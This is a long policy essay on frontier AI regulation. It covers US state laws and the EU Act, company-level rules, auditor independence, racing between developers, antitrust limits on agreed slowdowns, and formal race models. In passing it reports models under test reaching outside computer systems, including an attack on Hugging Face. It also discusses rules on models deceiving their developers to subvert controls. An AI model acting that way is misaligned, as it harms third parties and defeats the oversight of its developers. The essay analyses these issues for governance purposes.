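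Some customers might switch to Birch during the six-week delay, so the law can shift market shares. But nobody has ordered that shift, and Birch could just as easily lose market share if customers value the tests.

The sanctions do not change who owns a company either. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the Illinois law treats as large. The EU's maximum penalty for a developer with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, the strongest sanction in any of these regimes, but the developer keeps its owners and all its businesses.

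New York and Illinois require developers to disclose their owners. A privately held company has to list everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more, or held one in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50 percent. If Alder is private, it would have to name its cloud company. It would have to file a new statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York, or sooner if ownership of the model changed hands. Neither statute lets the state object to an owner. The statutes also don't expressly require a developer to list its suppliers or its stakes in other companies, although each agency can ask for more information on its form.

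### Duties beyond each release

Under these laws, a developer owes a transparency report only when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to outsiders, but other duties apply to the company all year round. Its framework has to cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to incidents, and the internal governance needed to carry out the framework. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. In Illinois, a large developer also needs an anonymous reporting channel, and the auditor has to assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority.

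The state laws also cover internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. The framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also describe how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively in this way. Quarterly summaries of these assessments are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot judge them.

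Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that in 2026 models under test reached computer systems outside their developers' control. In one incident, OpenAI models took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A law that applied only at release would have missed such events because the testing itself caused the harm.

The new state laws might not have covered these incidents. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours of a "critical safety incident", but they define the term narrowly. It includes a loss of control, or theft of or tampering with model weights, only if somebody dies or is physically injured. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert its controls, if this shows materially increased catastrophic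 risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. Breaking into a stranger's server does not qualify by itself, so a developer could have no duty to report even a serious break-in within 72 hours. The quarterly summary might cover it, but neither statute defines "internal use", and a developer could argue that testing a model is not using it.

A testing mandate can even add to this danger. Testing whether a model can attack computer networks requires letting it try, and more tests mean more chances for a mistake in the setup. The state frameworks' cybersecurity rules mainly concern the theft or alteration of model weights, and they do not set standards for isolating a model during testing.

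The White House Accord deals with the problem more directly. Its signatories promise controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They also promise an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems. All four promises concern how the company runs itself, regardless of what it releases. But no authority can enforce them, and the accord doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The text says only that turning these steps into law may make sense later.

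### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for company-wide rules in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. They want the law to cover a company based on its characteristics and to address all its risky activities. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

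Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case concerns what should trigger the law. When California was debating an earlier bill in 2024, many people expected capability to keep growing with the computing power used in training. Then OpenAI released o1, which performed better when it was given more time on each question, and o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. A threshold based on training compute would probably have missed o1-mini. It is also hard to decide what counts as training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. A law triggered by dangerous behaviour would avoid these problems but reward developers for not looking for such behaviour.

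The other part concerns risks that don't come from any single model. A spy might steal the secret of a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. One model might be a capable autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, while a weaker model in the same company has that knowledge but little ability to act on it. Testing each model separately could miss what they can do together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. Drugs rarely change in this way after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

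Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. They reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. The second, more serious objection is that if dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, a law aimed at a handful of big spenders will miss many of the risks. They admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, and say only that the leading companies would still need special rules.

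The state laws combine a model-based trigger, a revenue test, and duties that cover much of the company's behaviour. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered a similar combination a sensible intermediate step. The laws also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold, which meets some of the objection about o1, but not the part about computing power used to answer questions. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year and sells almost nothing escapes the framework and audit duties because its revenue is too low, whereas a spending trigger would cover it.

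Despite its name, entity-based regulation governs conduct by the working test, even though it covers the whole company. It could require disclosure, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or, at the strictest, the constant inspections and operating licences used in nuclear power. A licensing system could also limit the number of developers, but the other measures leave the company with the same owners, who profit from the same things. After a developer appoints a chief risk officer, somebody still has to check whether anyone acts on the officer's advice.

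### Costs that fall unevenly

Conduct rules can unintentionally change an industry's structure. Writing a framework, running a reporting channel and preparing for an audit cost money, and much of that cost does not depend on the developer's size. If the fixed part were $10 million a year, it would equal 2 percent of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million, but only 0.05 percent for one with $20 billion. A high enough fixed cost would discourage new developers or persuade small ones to sell to a larger company that already has compliance staff.

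It is uncertain how much an annual audit will cost. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, carried by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models when it investigated the company's Hugging Face incident. That figure leaves out salaries, and an annual audit might cost much more or less than an investigation of one incident. A cost of that size would be trivial for the largest developers but noticeable for a start-up.

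Legislators have mostly used thresholds to deal with this. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that a threshold based on training compute automatically exempts smaller developers, which helps competition. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same argument for a high spending trigger. Under the state laws, a developer below 10^26 operations has no duties, and one above that threshold with less than $500 million in revenue has only the basic ones, such as a short report with each release. The EU Act has no revenue test for its duties on systemic risk, so a small European developer that trains a large enough model faces the same core duties as Google.

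A company with $490 million in revenue has some reason to stay below the threshold. The states also count the revenue of affiliates, which they define as companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A start-up can therefore lose its exemption if a large technology company buys it outright. If the buyer takes only 30 percent, the start-up keeps its exemption unless that stake amounts to control, a term the statutes do not define. The rule slightly favours partial investments over full acquisitions, which legislators probably did not intend.

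The effect of the administrative charges on competition is also unclear. New York and Illinois both make large developers pay a "pro rata" share of the state's cost of running the law, without specifying what the share is proportional to. A charge proportional to revenue would hardly affect competition, whereas an equal charge for each company would burden the smallest one most. Every exemption that protects competition leaves some risk unregulated, since a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's.

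### Who may audit

These laws act on ownership only through their rules on auditors. Illinois forbids a large developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. This resembles structural separation, with auditing as the separated business. It also does well on the working test, because an auditor with no stake in the developer cannot gain from a rise in its share price, and nobody has to monitor whether such a stake influences the audit.

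The auditor's fee is a harder problem, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, but a developer unhappy with an audit can still hire a different auditor. The ban also mentions only the two parties, so read literally, it would let Alder hire an auditor in which Alder's cloud company owns a large share, as long as Alder itself owns none. California's SB 813 comes closer to covering this case, because it requires the state to consider whether a verifier depends on the developer "or its affiliates" for its operations or management. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards of independence. But SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a verifier, so its stricter criteria may affect few audits.

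The White House Accord calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" and leaves each company to find one. Its signatories will also meet to agree on standards, and the industry has asked for an antitrust waiver, which would let competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. An article in Lawfare proposes a more formal arrangement, in which a self-regulatory organisation would make rules that legally bind all frontier developers. A government agency would supervise the organisation, and members could appeal to the agency and then to the federal courts. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body. The article replies that carefully designing the body's governance and the agency's powers can prevent this, so the inspector's independence would again depend on who controls it.

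An auditor's independence also depends on what tools it can get. OpenAI gave METR the $400,000 worth of access for free, and METR did its analysis with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Free access may not count as a "financial interest" under the Illinois rule, and the gift does not show that METR's findings were wrong. But an auditor who has to read thousands of pages of logs may need a frontier model to do it, and only a few companies make one. In the market with three developers, Alder's auditor could use Alder's own model or buy access from one of Alder's two competitors.

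## The argument that some AI risks lie beyond conduct rules

In the market of Alder, Birch and Cedar, the testing law would have worked the same way if one cloud company had owned all three developers. A case for structural measures can start from that fact. If part of the danger from AI depends on how many developers there are and who owns them, a testing rule will not address that part. The claim that no other conduct rule will address it either is much harder to defend.

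### Four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. A testing mandate acts when a model has a certain property, such as a dangerous capability.
2. Some risks differ between two worlds that have identical models and identical test results but different numbers or owners of developers.
3. No other conduct rule removes that difference at an acceptable cost.
4. A structural measure does remove it.

The second premise provides a test for any particular risk. In one world, Alder, Birch and Cedar are independent companies, and each has a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. In the other, a single company owns all three, but the models and their test scores are the same. The test reports would therefore be the same in both worlds. If some kind of harm is still more likely in one of them, the reports leave out something that matters.

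The premise about what triggers a testing mandate slightly oversimplifies current laws, which also impose some duties on the company as a whole. But none of those safety duties changes with the number of rivals a developer has, and ownership has only a marginal effect.

Together, the first two premises prove only that testing is insufficient. For example, if two towns have identical cars that have all passed inspection, the town with more cars will have more collisions. Stricter inspections won't remove that difference, but a rule that everyone drives on the same side of the road removes much of it without limiting the number of cars or changing who owns them. The case for structural measures therefore depends on showing that AI has no equivalent of that rule and that changing the structure would work.

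### Structural risk

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe called risks of this kind "structural" in their 2019 article *Thinking About Risks From AI*. People had mostly divided the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which somebody uses a system to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division drew too much attention to the last step before the harm. They added a third category for risks that come from how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and from how that situation shapes the technology. For example, if AI makes it easier to find a country's hidden nuclear missiles, that country may fear a surprise attack and prepare to fire sooner. War then becomes more likely, even though no AI system has malfunctioned and nobody has misused one.

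Calling a risk structural doesn't show that a structural measure would help, because "structural" has a broader meaning here than in antitrust. It covers rivalry between states as well as the ownership of companies. A race between American and Chinese developers is a structural risk in this sense, but merging or breaking up American companies would not end it.

The three categories also overlap. If a thief steals a model and uses it to attack a hospital, that is misuse, but the thief has more places to steal from when there are ten developers than when there is one. If engineers miss a flaw because a rival was about to release a model, the resulting accident has a structural cause.

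### Which risks pass the two-worlds test

Racing is the risk that people discuss most. A developer that expects a rival to release first has a reason to shorten its safety work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes earlier work by Amanda Askell and colleagues that treats this as a collective action problem, in which every developer would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it gains by defecting. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute.

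Racing partly fails the test, because a race can change the models and therefore the results. A hurried developer may produce a model that fails its evaluations, and then a testing mandate can catch the problem. But a pass is weaker evidence that the model is safe if the developer was in a hurry. Suppose that in both worlds a developer reports no sign that its model deceives its makers, but its engineers looked for six months in one world and two weeks in the other. The reported result is the same, but the engineers are more likely to have missed something in the shorter search.

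There is some direct evidence that safety commitments depend on market position. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules that ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is very nearly the two-worlds test written into a company's own rules. If a model's safeguards fell short, Anthropic might pause if its rivals were far behind and carry on if one of them were close, although the model and its test results would be the same in both cases.

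One company's policy is limited evidence, and companies have sometimes slowed down without any legal duty. OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face incident, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, concludes that the leading companies don't need anyone's help. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that the two have a duopoly at the frontier, they would face enormous liability for a damaging cyberattack, and customers already punish unpredictable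 models.

Sacks is right that a company has selfish reasons to be careful, but those reasons may not be strong enough. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Anthropic now makes itself wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. One would expect this difference if a company acting alone could not be as cautious as it thought wise. The voluntary wait may also be shorter because it is a trial, since Amodei describes the voluntary measures as experiments.

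Competition can also make developers safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an interest in believing this, because it justifies Anthropic's presence at the frontier. Even if he is right, the premise can hold, because it requires only that the risk differ between the two worlds, not that more rivals always increase it.

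Three other risks pass the test to different degrees:

- Concentrated control passes most clearly, because an owner of all three developers has a kind of power that no evaluation of their models measures.
- Correlated failure, in which one flaw disables many users at once, passes less cleanly. It depends on how similar the models are as well as on who owns them.
- Conflicts of interest pass too. A test report reads the same whether or not the people who decide on a release also profit from selling the processors.

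### A speed limit for every developer

A conduct rule might deal with racing between developers, even though racing looks like a good case for structural measures. If the rule makes every developer wait, none of them falls behind by waiting.

Suppose Alder and Birch have each finished a new model and must decide whether to spend three more months on safety work. If both wait, each will earn $10 billion. If both release immediately, costly failures will reduce each company's profit to $7 billion. If only one waits, it will earn $4 billion and the other $12 billion. Alder therefore earns more by releasing immediately, whether Birch waits ($12 billion instead of $10 billion) or releases ($7 billion instead of $4 billion). Birch faces the same choice, so both release, and each earns $3 billion less than if both had waited.

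A statute can change these incentives by penalizing early release. A penalty of more than $3 billion would make waiting the better choice for both companies if the regulator caught every offender. If it caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed $6 billion. The figures are invented, but a state penalty of $1 million would hardly matter when billions are at stake. A regulator that could block a release would not need to rely on fines.

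Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November 2026, outlines a federal law of this kind. Diario TI describes five elements:

- Frontier developers would have to assess risks whenever they began to train a new model or use it internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
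- A much more capable model could not help build the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
- An agency could stop training or deployment above certain levels of capability if safety had not improved to match.

Amodei prefers such capability thresholds to a compute cap, which is a legal limit on the computing power that one training run may use or one developer may hold, but he does not propose values for the thresholds. A compute cap would be easier to check, because processors are physical and use a lot of electricity, but it would also stop harmless training runs and miss dangerous methods that need little computing power. A capability threshold targets the danger directly, but it requires someone to measure capability before the training run ends and to decide how much safety is enough.

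Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. Their bill would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei opposes a ban or a pause, mainly because he fears that authoritarian states would develop such AI first and thinks careful developers can build AI safely.

All of these, even the ban, are conduct rules by the working test, because a regulator has to keep watching the companies, which could be very difficult. Suppose an engineer at Alder uses the new model to speed up a program that reads test logs. The faster program helps both the safety team and the people training the next model. A regulator would have to judge thousands of uses like this inside the company. Detecting when Google's software favours Google's own advertising exchange is a similar problem.

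Amodei relies on the embedded evaluators to solve that problem and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi writes that developers have so far let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that gives the regulator little information. Anthropic already has one framework for California's statute and a separate policy of its own.

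A national limit also would not bind developers in other countries. Sacks considers China very unlikely to join a global agreement, and Amodei treats international coordination as a separate and harder step. Domestic developers could spend a 90-day wait hiring researchers and building data centres, and start the next round with more resources. The limit would still give safety teams time, but it would not stop developers from competing.

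Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the EU AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or pre-market testing. A legislature could extend a conduct rule to cover them, so this is a flaw in the current Act rather than a limit on conduct rules in general.

Nobody has shown that every conduct rule would fail to curb racing between AI developers. A binding limit on the pace of development directly addresses the incentive to race, at least within one country. Its main weakness is the cost of supervision, which is unknown because no government has tried such a limit.

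### Slowing down by agreement

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei arguing that companies should work together voluntarily without waiting for Congress, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. But even if Alder and Birch in the example promised to cooperate, each would still earn $2 billion more by breaking the promise while the other kept it.

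The companies might keep the agreement anyway if they expected to face each other many times. If Alder released a model early, Birch could end its own restraint, and both would lose the benefits of cooperation in later rounds. This threat works only if Birch finds out quickly. A public release is obvious, but a training run can go on for months without outsiders knowing. Alder might also abandon the agreement over a suspected violation that never happened. That is why Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to making any commitment about pace verifiable. An agreement also binds only those who join it. According to Diario TI, Amodei now says that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

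An agreement that solved these problems could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few types as illegal *per se*, without that comparison, and these usually include agreements between competitors to restrict output.

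Felstead applies these rules to four arrangements for pausing development, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each, if one developer's model failed an evaluation, the others would pause similar work.

| Arrangement | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, because nobody has agreed to anything |
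| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals | Considerable; a court could find it illegal *per se* |
| Mutual auditor | A contract with an auditor that all developers share | Still present, with a better argument for the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirement | A statute or regulation | None |

The antitrust risk of a private arrangement tends to rise with the strength of the commitment. A voluntary pause is lawful, but any developer can abandon it. A contract is more reliable, but it is also the clearest case of competitors agreeing to produce less. Only a legal requirement is both binding and safe from antitrust law.

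The companies could reply that their purpose is to protect the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competition on price would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings and bridges. The Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is unreasonable. It said that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", and that engineers who wanted one had to ask Congress.

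That reasoning is a serious obstacle to an agreed slowdown, whose rationale is that competition has become dangerous, but less of an obstacle to other kinds of cooperation. The Court accepted that some professional rules can promote competition. Developers could argue that a common test for models does this by helping customers compare products and making them more willing to buy. That argument would be much harder to make for a promise to delay the next model by six months. European law may make a similar distinction. Huijts thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible under the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements, as long as they do not keep new companies out.

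### The waiver debate of autumn 2026

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed it the same day. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express). Most of the response was critical, but critics made two different objections.

Some said the companies did not need a waiver. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, according to an analysis on Mondaq. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair under Biden, said that existing laws were sufficient to deal with dangerous products and that AI was not exempt. Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver, and his company had been discussing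 safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks without one.

Others thought the request was self-serving. Andrew Ferguson, the current FTC chairman, said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of companies with the same commercial interests should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and offered their own way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that an unrestrained race for customers and investors is dangerous,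 but asked why the company he thought was winning that race should help police it.

It is reasonable to suspect that safety rules could favor the companies that help write them. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that a company which helps set a safety threshold can influence when, or whether, a rival's model passes it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that expensive rules would crush new companies. That prediction doesn't fit Amodei's later proposal well, because he would exempt everyone behind the frontier. But a company that caught up would have to obey thresholds it had no part in choosing, while older developers might already have models on the market that exceed those thresholds.

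The claim that nobody needs a waiver is right about some kinds of cooperation and doubtful about others. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Two developers that warn each other about a new way to break their safeguards are doing something similar. Mondaq distinguishes this from talks about release dates, training budgets or the pace of innovation, which are closer to what cartels discuss. Amodei had asked only for permission to hold "conversations", but by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Lehane's talks with Anthropic and Google show that the companies can discuss safety under current law, but not that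 they can agree on how fast to develop AI.

Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that anybody at a frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". He referred to the 2014 statement, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. In April his predecessor, Omeed Assefi, had said that the division was monitoring cooperation in AI but was open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

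Developers that want more than a meeting can already ask the department for a business review letter stating how it may respond to a planned venture. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks that existing routes like this leave more room for joint safety work than those arguing over a waiver suggest. Felstead proposes three ways to provide more certainty.

The first is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Under that law, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government can limit its liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so it may not protect a pause. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses with specific safety triggers, a time limit and a transparent process that outsiders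 can review.

His second proposal follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted an equivalent for AI, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, which would exempt companies that provide or exchange "information or assistance" to reduce the risks of frontier models. The bill would clearly protect a warning about a dangerous flaw, but it might not cover a slowdown, because a promise not to train a model is neither information nor, in any ordinary sense, assistance.

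Finally, the agencies could issue guidelines with a safe harbour, a description of cooperation that they promise not to challenge. Their guidelines of 2000 had safe harbours for companies with no more than 20 percent of a market, and for joint research where at least three other independent efforts could take its place. Neither condition suits an industry with so few leading companies. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026. They had issued none by July, according to aicentral, and do not seem to have issued one since. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, most of a panel of antitrust experts rejected an exemption, though many of them still wanted guidance. One cited *Professional Engineers* to warn that the agencies may have no authority to weigh safety against competition.

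Guidance would also leave the companies open to private lawsuits. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege an illegal agreement to slow development, and cite Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing" and other executives' public support, according to Legal 500. Public support for an essay seems weak evidence of an agreement, and courts have refused to treat parallel behaviour alone as one. But the companies still have to pay lawyers to defend the case, and a promise by the Justice Department not to sue would not have stopped it.

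A coordinated slowdown therefore probably needs an act of Congress, however the companies go about it. A mandatory limit has clear advantages over an exemption, because it would bind developers that don't want to cooperate and a public agency could set the terms. In September, Amodei similarly called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation and prefers what the president called "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It has also set up a task force, with Ferguson as a vice chair, to consider how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Liability may discourage recklessness, but it cannot assure Alder that Birch will also slow down.

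### Whether changing the structure would do better

A structural measure can turn one of the two worlds into the other. If one owner bought both Alder and Birch, it would earn $20 billion by waiting to release both models, $16 billion by releasing one early, and $14 billion by releasing both early. It would therefore wait, and no regulator would have to set a penalty or watch the release dates.

This result depends on the example's assumption that the companies themselves pay for the failures. If most of the harm fell on strangers who could not sue, even a single owner might release both models early, because a merger removes the fear of being overtaken but gives the owner no new reason to avoid harming other people.

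The merger would also increase the danger of concentrated control, because one company would control both models. OpenAI's charter contains a voluntary version of this trade-off. As Felstead quotes it, the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). The charter does not define a safety-conscious project. Carrying out the promise would combine two rival efforts, and Felstead thinks that doing so could itself violate the Sherman Act.

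The four premises also hold conduct rules to a stricter standard than structural measures. Both have to work, but only conduct rules have to do so without unacceptable drawbacks. If both have to meet the same standard, a limit on pace looks like the better first response to racing, because Congress could repeal it more easily than anyone could undo a merger. But a limit on pace would not reduce concentrated control. If Alder, Birch and Cedar belonged to one owner, making them all wait 90 days would leave that owner as powerful as before. A conduct rule would have to govern how the owner used that power for as long as the owner held it.

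## The number of developers

Structural measures can raise or lower the number of frontier developers. In the market of Alder, Birch and Cedar, a court that split Alder in two would create a fourth developer. A merger of Alder and Birch would leave two, a joint project that absorbed all three would leave one, and a law that allowed only three licences would keep the number at three. Having fewer developers probably reduces racing, but more users then rely on each model, and whoever controls a model has more power.

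### Why more teams may take less care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known formal argument for having fewer developers. In the paper's model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only the winner's system matters.

Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

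A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a working AI, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount, ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Taking a win from a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

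*s* = µ/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least as large as *en*.

The number of teams matters because it changes the harm a team expects from cutting corners. A team with four rivals expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do than a team with one rival, but it gains just as much from cutting corners. Enmity raises that gain, and a high µ lowers it, because skill then decides the race and skipping precautions helps little.

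Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. A lead of Δ lets it choose *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the runner-up to cut its own safety and overtake. With more teams, the best two tend to be closer together, so the leader has less room for caution. For µ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

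| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row. Lower enmity generally reduces the risk, and the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. Public knowledge of capabilities is sometimes safer than private knowledge. If µ falls to 1 and *e* is 0.5, the risk with two teams is 42 percent when both capabilities are public and 56 percent when each team knows only its own.

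However, adding teams can reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1 percent for two teams to 0.5 percent for five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging groups to merge would be the most helpful way to change the number of developers. They thought dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if someone made sure the divided teams did not remember each other's capabilities. That condition is a problem for a breakup of Alder, because the engineers in its two halves would know each other's work very well.

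The teams would also be better off if they could all be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a team's expected payoff as the average level of safety multiplied by 1/*n* + (*n* − 1)(1 − *e*)/*n*. For five fully informed teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, each team's expected payoff is about 0.07, compared with 0.2 if all five took complete precautions. A windfall clause, which is a company's promise to give away much of any extremely large profit from AI, would make winning less valuable, so it could weaken the race without reducing the number of teams.

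In this simple model, teams choose their level of safety once, the race ends with the first success, and a lone team would take every precaution because it has no competitors. A real monopolist might still hurry because its investors want a return.

### What later models add

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how labs decide what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. In the model, a faster lab has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, so it goes faster than the labs would if they decided together.

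Gan starts from a scenario in which three companies working at full speed have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. That figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The period of danger begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Arrangement | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
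|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common limit | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs under a common limit that adds at most a year | 30 months | 47% |

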